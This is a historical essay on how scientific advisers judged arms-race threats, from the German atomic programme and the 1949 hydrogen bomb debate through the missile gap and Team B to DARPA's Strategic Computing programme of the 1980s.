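In June 1942, German physicists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was looking for new weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, was sceptical about a bomb, and the government gave up on building one, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Speer and the scientists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which they thought too late for the war, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains in its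 article on arms-race claims. Reactor research continued on a modest scale.

In the same month, Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence on the German programme, and the warning supported his own request to speed up American work. He was right that German physicists were capable, but wrong to assume they would make the same choice as the Americans. In December Bush judged a German bomb in 1943 highly improbable, rather than simply passing on the most alarming estimate he had.

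German advisers also influenced the outcome by not asking for a larger project. After the war, the British held ten German scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and recorded their conversations. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes Heisenberg telling the others that in spring 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men on the project. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son mentioned in Einstein's letter, suggested that the physicists had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed. Another of the ten, Erich Bagge, said it was absurd to claim this of all of them. Walker treats the moral explanation as a legend that the group constructed after Hiroshima, and these men had good reason to prefer it.

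### Was the fear reasonable?

Given what the advisers knew in 1942, they were justified in calling for a crash programme to build the atomic bomb. Germany had discovered fission, still had some excellent physicists and had begun a military programme before the United States did. If Hitler alone had obtained the bomb, the Allies might have lost the war. The American programme's cost was large but bearable, at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product in 1944. Even the Bulletin's article, which considers the race a mistake, says the scientists were "surely right" to call for a crash programme with the intelligence they had.

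The advisers are easier to criticise for how slowly they revised their view. Frisch and Peierls's claim that Germany could hide its plant was plausible in 1940. By December 1942, Bush was planning several large industrial plants, which reflected the best American estimate of what a bomb required. A comparable German effort would have been much harder to hide, especially in a country under air attack and short of labour, so the absence of any sign of one had become evidence against it. But Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, did not appoint a dedicated group to gather intelligence on the German programme until late 1943.

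### After the German threat had gone

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no meaningful progress. Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while contrary possibilities remained. Alsos, a US scientific intelligence mission, found much better evidence in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later described the captured documents as irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

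The project did not slow down when Germany dropped out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he saw that the project had lost its original purpose, but his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the government had already spent most of the money. Advisers had also had a second reason to build the bomb since 1941, when the MAUD Committee argued that no country could risk being without one. Anyone who accepted that argument had no reason to stop because Germany was no longer a competitor.

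People who had argued for building the bomb mainly because of the German threat were more likely to change their minds. Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he would have "never lifted a finger".

The Soviet Union did respond to the American programme, so advisers who had feared Germany helped to start a competition with the Soviets. Walker finds it difficult to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project, as the American programme became known, and the bombing of Japan. According to the Department of Energy's history, Soviet intelligence probably got its first warning from British discussions of the MAUD report.

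### The General Advisory Committee in October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks. Yet the physicist and former weapons-laboratory director Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in government treated the test as a great surprise.

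Most proposals for a response involved more or better fission bombs. The exception was a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". A fission bomb inside it would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding it, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit the size of the explosion.

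The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons development, put the question to its General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee, whose nine members had all been leading figures in wartime scientific projects. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

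The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, but did not recommend general restraint. It asked for studies of how to produce more nuclear explosive material, for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons, and for a "booster" programme, in which a little fusion fuel would make a fission bomb more efficient.

The members estimated that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They warned that only a full test, not theory or small experiments, could show whether a design worked. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical problems to support his moral objections. York considers the estimate about as favourable as the state of knowledge allowed, and it is hard to see why a committee trying to mislead the government would have included it.

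The committee could not estimate the Super's cost, and thought it might be cheaper or more expensive than fission bombs for the area it destroyed. Smaller hydrogen bombs had no chance of being an economical alternative to fission bombs. The Super's advantage was therefore its enormous explosive power, which was also the basis of the moral objection. A single bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, and no military target was that large, so using it would mean deciding to kill vast numbers of civilians.

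All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment", but they disagreed about how binding the refusal should be and explained their reasons in two annexes.

Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. They wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building the hydrogen bomb, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that an American refusal would set an example and limit "the totality of war".

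Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the other annex. Their language was harsher, and they called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal was more conditional, because they wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a cheating country's test, even without inspectors. The committee's technical findings support this idea, because a country would find it very hard to acquire a reliable weapon secretly if it couldn't trust a design without exploding it and couldn't hide the explosion.

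Seaborg did not share the view of the eight. He had written to Oppenheimer before the meeting that he deplored the prospect of a hydrogen bomb programme but could not conclude that the country should refrain from one. At the 1954 hearing that cost Oppenheimer his security clearance, the government's lawyer pressed him on his claim of "surprising unanimity" and asked whether the majority annex had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

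### The campaign for the bomb and Truman's decision

The campaign for the Super had started before the committee met, and was one reason for the meeting. York names its advocates as Edward Teller at Los Alamos, who had argued for the weapon for years, and Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Wendell Latimer at Berkeley. Their allies in government were Lewis Strauss, an Atomic Energy commissioner; Robert LeBaron at the Pentagon; Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy; and McMahon's chief of staff, William Borden.

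Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would build it sooner or later, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between it and any other weapon.

The advocates also had people where the decision would go next. The General Advisory Committee formally reported only to the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, agreed with its advice. But in their memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners acknowledged that they could not settle the question themselves. Strauss, McMahon and LeBaron could continue the argument in Congress, at the Pentagon and with the president. The advisory committee reviewed its position in early December, and Oppenheimer reported that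 no member wished to change it.

President Harry Truman had meanwhile given the question to a special committee of three: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the defence secretary; and Lilienthal. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed a crash programme, so the decisive view was that of Acheson, who sided with Johnson. The three took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal had signed it but explained his objections at the meeting, which lasted only a few minutes. Truman announced the same day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

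The advisers, commissioners, campaigners and officials York names, plus the special committee and Truman, number about two dozen. Others gave evidence or worked on the papers, but the public could not join the debate because it didn't know the details. The General Advisory Committee had wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement.

Truman had well-informed advisers on both sides of the hydrogen bomb debate who could answer each other, unlike a leader advised by Lindemann alone. Both sides thought the bomb could probably be built. Having both sides represented did not settle the matter, because they disagreed less about numbers than about whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be dangerous if America had only fission bombs, and whether some weapons were too destructive to make.

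The technical uncertainty was also real. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* still called it "impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. In 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised the design that worked.

### Could the United States have waited?

Waiting could have succeeded if the Soviet Union had also held back, or if the United States had remained safe even with the Soviets going ahead.

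The evidence that the Soviet Union would have held back if the United States had is weak. York writes that both countries studied the hydrogen bomb for years before beginning high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. Truman's announcement therefore did not start the Soviet effort. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued its programme. He was writing decades later, but by then he was a famous dissident who supported arms control and had no obvious reason to excuse American hawks.

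York accepts that the Soviet Union would probably have ignored an American pause. He asks how much this would have harmed the United States, starting from the dates of the actual tests. The United States exploded "Mike", its first true hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952, with a force of 10 million tons of TNT. A Soviet test in August 1953 used some fusion fuel, but its yield was only a few hundred thousand tons. The United States had already tested "King", a pure fission bomb of 500,000 tons. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb comparable in design to the American hydrogen bombs on 23 November 1955.

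In York's alternative history, the United States forgoes the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs, and begins a crash programme after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. At the same pace, the later programme would have produced a test around April or May 1956. York expects it would have been somewhat faster because of better computers and several more years of theory and booster work.

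| | First US hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | About 1 to 3 years ahead |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

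The Soviet test comes later in the most probable case because, without Mike, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed. They also could not have studied Mike's fallout for clues, although York says only that the fallout "may well" have helped them. The worst case doesn't depend on either point. York argues that even in that case a lead of a few months would have meant little, because turning a prototype into a large number of deployed weapons usually takes several years.

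York's argument is weakest on when the United States would have developed a hydrogen bomb. He assumes that somebody would have found the Teller–Ulam design roughly on schedule. But the idea came during calculations for "George", a 1951 test that the United States had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Although the General Advisory Committee endorsed booster tests, George might never have taken place under its policy. If the insight had come two years later than York expects, the Soviet Union could have had a real lead.

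York argues that the existing stock of fission bombs, including a few as large as King, would still have deterred an attack in that case. The majority annex made much the same argument in 1949. This is the strongest argument for waiting in 1950, but it did not apply when Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb in 1942. The United States then had no comparable weapon with which to answer a German one, so a mistaken delay could have been disastrous. Truman already had an arsenal, so a mistaken delay would probably have meant some loss of prestige and a period of anxiety, though nobody can know how Stalin's successors would have behaved with a temporary lead.

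York thinks the chance that a delay would have led to an agreement against hydrogen bombs was much less than 50%. He still thinks that chance justified a small risk, because Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were in power by the mid-1950s, took arms limitation more seriously than Truman and Stalin had.

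## How did advisers come to overestimate Soviet missiles and bombers?

By the end of 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and American advisers wanted to know how many the Soviet Union could deliver. They had little information, because the Soviet government kept foreigners out of most of the country. For most of the 1950s, Western intelligence had no secret sources with access to Soviet missile programmes, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. In 1955 a panel under James Killian urged President Eisenhower to get better information. The Gaither panel in 1957 and Team B in 1976 reached alarming conclusions without that information.

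### The Killian panel

Killian was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1954, Eisenhower had asked scientists how technology could help protect the country against a surprise attack. More than forty of them worked on the report, which they delivered in February 1955.

The panel recommended giving the ballistic missile programme top national priority, as Killian later recalled in *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*. It also wanted a missile with a range of 1,500 miles, which could reach Soviet targets from allied territory. Eisenhower agreed to push both, but he told the National Security Council that he would build only a few as a threat, "not 1000 or more", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). His defence secretary, Charles Wilson, worried that Congress would always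 pay for new projects and never cancel old ones.

The scientists were right about the engineering. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the White House, later reported that every major missile programme could produce a prototype roughly on schedule. He also reported that there were now powerful warheads light enough for a missile, which others had doubted was possible four years earlier (Kistiakowsky, in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*).

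The panel's advice on intelligence had more influence on what followed. It asked for more "hard facts" to reduce the danger of "gross overestimation or gross under-estimation of the threat", according to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. It wanted work to begin at once on very small satellites, with large surveillance satellites to follow when rockets could lift them. It also asked how far an enemy might be feeding false information to American intelligence.

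Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, had already persuaded Eisenhower in November 1954 to approve the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Soviet air force had shown off new heavy bombers over Moscow in 1955, apparently flying some of them past the crowd twice. In August 1956 American intelligence expected the Soviets to have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. U-2 photographs helped show that they would have far fewer. As late as 1972, the Soviet Union had only 195, including tankers.

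The Killian panel also underestimated how long the United States would keep a large military advantage. It expected the advantage to end between 1958 and 1960, and in August 1955 its members moved their estimate towards 1958. The advantage lasted well into the 1960s.

### The Gaither report

The Gaither panel grew out of a question about fallout shelters. In April 1957 the National Security Council asked for a study of how best to protect civilians in a nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the boards of the Ford Foundation and the RAND Corporation, ran the study until he fell ill in September. Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, and William Foster, a chemical company executive, replaced him. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists colleagues from universities, foundations, the military and several companies. Two came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which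 had helped develop the Nike anti-aircraft missile that the panel wanted at bomber bases. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official, drafted much of the report.

The Security Resources Panel (1957) ranked missiles and bombers above shelters. Critics have often accused it of exceeding its brief, but the panel said the government had also asked it to study the deterrent value of American nuclear forces.

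The panel reported that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and was growing one and a half times as fast. It also reported that Soviet spending on the armed forces and heavy industry together already matched American spending. If these trends continued and American military spending stayed flat, the Soviets might be spending twice as much as the Americans on their military within a decade. The panel thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). By 1959 it might be able to attack with them, and the bombers of the US Strategic Air Command would be almost defenceless.

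The panel wrote that it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". This wording put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted the conclusion, and a government with few sources inside the Soviet Union could hardly meet it. Several pages later, the panel admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It asked for better intelligence, even at some risk, but did not wait for it before recommending that the planned ICBM force grow from 80 to 600 missiles and the shorter-range force from 60 to 240.

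The highest-priority measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Air defence, missile defence and shelters would cost another $25 billion. The extra spending would peak at nearly $12 billion in 1961, about 31% of the existing annual defence budget of $38 billion.

### What Eisenhower accepted

Eisenhower praised the panel's work when it briefed him on 7 November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. But he doubted that Americans would accept the cost. He said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on their people, but that his government could not (the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957)).

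John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, objected instead that more weapons would not necessarily contain the Soviet Union, because it had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. He added that if the United States built shelters for its own people while its European allies had none, it could expect to lose those allies.

Two months later, the government accepted only part of the panel's advice. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* shows that the Pentagon agreed to keep more bombers ready for take-off and would raise the number on alert from 157 to 515 by mid-1959. It also planned to have the first three Polaris missile submarines in service well before the panel's deadline. But it planned 130 ICBMs instead of the 600 the panel wanted, and 120 shorter-range missiles instead of 240. It refused to build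 blast shelters for bombers because these would not protect the runways. Eisenhower never paid for a national programme of fallout shelters.

At the end of the November meeting, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long the discussion stayed secret. Two weeks later, Foster spoke about the country's position at a confidential business meeting, as recorded in *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* (Livingston and Foster, 1958). On 20 December, The Washington Post published an account of the report that included most of its recommendations. Officials discussed releasing the recommendations, but they worried more about the timetable of American weakness because of its effect on allies. The public could not check the grounds for the panel's alarm for fifteen years, until a review committee released the full text in 1973 after an appeal from The New York Times.

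### The missile gap in numbers

The "missile gap" was the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. American intelligence agencies gave their joint judgements, and recorded dissents, in National Intelligence Estimates. The figures below are for Soviet ICBM launchers in service in mid-1961.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Other agencies' figures |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Air Force: 185 |
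| August 1960 | CIA: between the other two | Army and Navy: about 50; Air Force: about 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force: about 50 |
| Later count | 4 | |

The September figure was the first based on good satellite coverage. By then the agencies had examined more than half of the areas where they most expected to find ICBMs, and their figure allowed for a few hidden sites. They reached the count of four only after studying the whole Soviet programme through the 1960s.

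Early estimates were easy to misread. In 1958 the intelligence agencies calculated how soon the Soviet Union could field various numbers of ICBMs, and warned in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* that these were "arbitrarily-selected quantities". They were estimating what the Soviets could achieve with a determined effort, not predicting that they would make one. Defence secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one.

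In August 1959 the Hyland panel, a group of outside experts, found good reason to lower the estimates. It had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights since the previous November, but there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Even so, it thought 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962. The agencies then forecast the number of launchers, basing the low end on the output of one factory and the high end on two. They had taken continued testing as a sign that large-scale deployment would follow, not knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, which was powerful but too cumbersome for wide use.

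Soviet boasting made the overestimates worse. Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June, although the Killian panel had asked the agencies to look for this kind of deception.

The military services also tended to produce estimates that suited their budgets. The Air Force, which flew the bombers and would own most of the new missiles, had the highest figures for Soviet ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had the lowest. Their interests happened to favour more accurate figures, but their estimate of about 50 for mid-1961 was still more than ten times too high. Some of the threat was real. The September 1961 estimate put Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe, and the new evidence supported that figure.

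### How analysts treated the missing missiles

Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, tried to work out what a large Soviet missile programme would look like from outside. Using what American contractors told his team about deploying missiles, he estimated that a force of 500 would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. Such an effort should have left signs all over the country. In April 1960 a joint working group finished checking about 95 suspected launch sites. It found no operational sites outside the known test range, though it rated four other places as possible.

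The Air Force answered that American intelligence had failed to find the evidence. Nobody could rule this out in 1960, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. But the argument gave the Air Force a reason to raise its forecasts while the other agencies were cutting theirs.

How much a failed search should reduce an analyst's suspicion depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a large programme exists, and that a search would miss it one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If the search would miss it nine times in ten, the chance falls only to about 47%. After a poor search, the analyst can reasonably keep most of his original suspicion, but finding nothing gives him no reason to become more suspicious.

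### Why Eisenhower could not publish the photographs

Eisenhower's strongest evidence against the missile gap came from U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, which broke international law. The Soviets could track the flights and had complained about them in private, but both governments had kept them from the public. Publishing the pictures would have meant admitting the flights, which could have forced Khrushchev to respond, embarrassed the countries that provided bases and shown the Soviets what American cameras could see. Eisenhower also hoped for an arms control agreement, and he was worried enough about Soviet objections to stop the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy.

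Even if made public, the U-2 photographs would not have settled the argument over Soviet missiles. They covered the main test centres well but most possible deployment areas poorly, so a sceptical senator could have asked whether missiles were deployed elsewhere. The flights were no longer secret after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, but Eisenhower still lacked proof that no large missile force existed.

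His officials therefore had to ask people to trust them. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the gap had disappeared because analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do as well as what they could do. Senators suspected that the government had changed its method to get a convenient answer. Lyndon Johnson's committees then questioned Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, in what Bird and Bird's collection calls the roughest hearing of the dispute. The new method was an improvement, but the estimates were still far too high.

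John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes press reports claiming that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the Americans had none. The United States had in fact deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and was probably already ahead.

The first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite flew in August 1960 and returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Better coverage in 1961, along with reports from the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky, ended the belief in a missile gap. Forecasts also improved. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies expected 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), while the Air Force expected about 250. The later count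 was 91.

### Kennedy's build-up

Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, before the estimates collapsed. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. The build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans, far more than the 600 ICBMs that the Gaither panel had asked for and Eisenhower had refused.

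The false estimates cannot explain the whole American build-up. Eisenhower had increased his own planned missile force before leaving office, Congress and the Air Force wanted more missiles, and Kennedy had promised to strengthen the country's defences. Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Gresham, so the final number was also a compromise. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly, and by October 1972 it had about 1,527 ICBM launchers.

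### Team B

Team B grew out of the opposite complaint, that the CIA had underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the missiles the Soviets later deployed, and found that most of the forecasts had been too low. He had a good case. McNamara had said in 1965 that there was no sign of the Soviets seeking a nuclear force as large as America's, but in 1972 they had nearly 50% more ICBM launchers than the United States.

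The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included Edward Teller, asked for a rival assessment of Soviet forces. William Colby, the head of the CIA, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the following year. Three outside panels then worked from the same secret information as the CIA's own analysts, who became "Team A". One panel studied Soviet air defences, another missile accuracy, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. People usually mean the third panel when they refer to "Team B". It was led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, and its advisers included Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither report.

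Pipes's team said openly that its members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. Nobody set up a third team to argue that the CIA's estimates were too high. A one-sided critic can still be useful if the official view leans the other way, but Pipes's team was useful in this way only if Wohlstetter's complaint about the 1960s was still true in 1976.

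Team B argued that the CIA had paid too much attention to counting weapons and too little to Soviet history and military doctrine. It said American analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders thought as they did and wanted enough weapons to deter an attack. Team B believed the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

This was a fair question, since a photograph of a missile doesn't show what its owner plans to do with it. But Team B's theory of Soviet aims also shaped how it read gaps in the evidence. The Soviets had long studied ways to find submarines without listening for them, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this hard to understand given the effort involved, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system that the Americans had failed to detect. The Air Force could at least point to areas that the U-2 had not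 photographed. Team B treated the lack of a sighting as a possible sign of Soviet success, so by its reasoning no search could have reassured it.

Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had around 235. It also saw no sign that economic difficulties were restraining Soviet strategic forces, and did not expect them to soon. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976, the year of Team B's report, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown.

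### The case for Team B

Pipes and other defenders said critics had judged the team by weapon counts when its subject was Soviet intentions. They could point to Soviet military writings that discussed victory in a nuclear war, and to the CIA's own correction in 1976, when it roughly doubled its estimate of defence spending as a share of the Soviet economy, from 6–8% to 11–13%.

That correction supports Team B's case less than it seems to. The CIA raised its estimate of the military share of Soviet output mainly because it had learned that Soviet factories were less efficient than it thought, so the same tanks and missiles cost more to make. It had not found hidden weapons. A country that needs twice the effort to build a given force may be more committed to arming, as Team B's supporters argued, but it will also find that effort harder to sustain.

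The stronger defence of Team B is that the agencies had underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s and needed a challenge. By the mid-1970s, however, they were making the opposite error. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Team B was therefore pushing up estimates that were already too high. This matches the case in Krishna and Morgan's model where adding an adviser with a stronger bias in the same direction cannot help.

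### Why the Killian panel did better

Sprague, the historian James Baxter and General James Doolittle worked on both the Killian and Gaither studies, so having better members does not explain the Killian panel's record. The panel was also worried about the Soviet Union, as its call for a top-priority missile programme shows.

The Killian panel's missile forecasts were easier to make because they were about what American engineers could build, which its members knew well and could test. The Gaither panel had to judge Soviet production from outside, and Team B had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted. Some of the Killian panel's good reputation therefore comes from having had easier questions, and when it tried to predict the balance of power, it was too pessimistic as well.

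The panels differed more in how much their advice depended on being right about the Soviet Union. Spy planes and satellites were worth having whether the Soviet Union was strong or weak, and they would show which it was. The Killian panel had also allowed for errors in both directions. By contrast, the case for 600 ICBMs was much weaker if the Soviets had only a handful, and Team B named no observation that would have proved it wrong.

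Some of the Gaither panel's advice was sound whether the Soviets had four missiles or two hundred. Having bombers ready to take off within minutes would make them harder to destroy on the ground, and it was cheap compared with the panel's other proposals. In January 1958, Eisenhower took that advice but cut the ICBM request by more than three-quarters. More than three years later, every intelligence agency except the Air Force's agreed that the Soviets had very few ICBMs.

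## When did advisers spread a competition, and when did they slow one?

The Gaither panel and Team B overstated Soviet strength. In 1983, American officials won money for a military AI programme partly by overstating the strength of Japan, an ally. In 1986, four Chinese scientists asked their government to respond to foreign technology programmes, including the American missile defence programme. Soviet physicists argued against copying the missile defence programme, and an American biologist argued against germ weapons. Both governments listened, though neither case is a simple success for restraint.

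### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Engineers used to sort computers into four generations by their electronics, from vacuum tubes to chips holding many thousands of transistors. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation that could reason. The team had only 40 researchers, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*.

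Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take over a technology Americans had invented. They wanted a centrally planned national effort on the scale of the space programme, according to a newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?* Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, as one of the institutions that could organise a response.

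Roland and Shiman (2002) point out in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA had paid for Feigenbaum's research for years. He had also co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which both won contracts under the programme that followed. He stood to gain if Congress believed his warning, though he may well have been entirely sincere.

The warning was plausible in 1983. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, and an official could reasonably fear that software would be next.

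### How DARPA used the Japanese threat

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, began planning a large new programme in 1981. He thought tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers short of money, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he asked for roughly $650–730 million over six years. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology.

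Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, told Kahn to add military uses to his plan, because Congress would want to know what it was buying. In Kahn's next version, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the foreign threat, but the three fields of research stayed the same. Kahn evidently wanted the research for its own sake and could justify it by pointing to either country.

Some people in Congress were more worried about Japan than DARPA was. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that the agency seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He recommended giving DARPA substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

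Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and working on the wrong approach, but they still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. This was plain threat inflation, since Cooper presented Congress with a threat he didn't believe in. The Air Force officers who overestimated Soviet missiles in 1960 seem mostly to have believed their own figures.

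President Reagan signed the Strategic Computing programme into law in December 1983. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on its military uses a year later, after funding had begun. DARPA had paid for the study and supplied its executive secretary. The board endorsed the programme, but two members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of a major IBM operating system, thought the plan stressed "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, the president of the research corporation MITRE, said the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers.

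### What Strategic Computing delivered

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan published in October 1983, put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It included three demonstration projects: a driverless vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help fighter pilots handle information, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA manager Clinton Kelly helped choose projects that the research might plausibly support and that would appeal to the armed services.

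DARPA expected these projects to "pull" the research along. For example, it wanted a reconnaissance vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. Engineers estimated that its vision system would have to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when existing computers managed 30 to 40 million. DARPA started building the vehicle at the same time as the research meant to produce the computers it needed, which had to be hundreds or even thousands of times faster.

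Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to pass a public demonstration every year, so it relied on techniques that already worked. In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, above the required 10, and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8. That summer, a team from another company, Hughes, had got the vehicle to plan its own route from a digital map and follow it across open country, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the project with the next major advance in autonomous outdoor driving.

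But the army had never asked for the vehicle. One officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University carried on with their own vehicles, and the Pentagon returned to the idea in the 1990s, this time with the army sharing the cost.

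The naval system did best of the three. Staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters used the test version in their daily work and told the developers what to fix. The air force gave the pilot's associate money and people, but the system never got beyond simulators.

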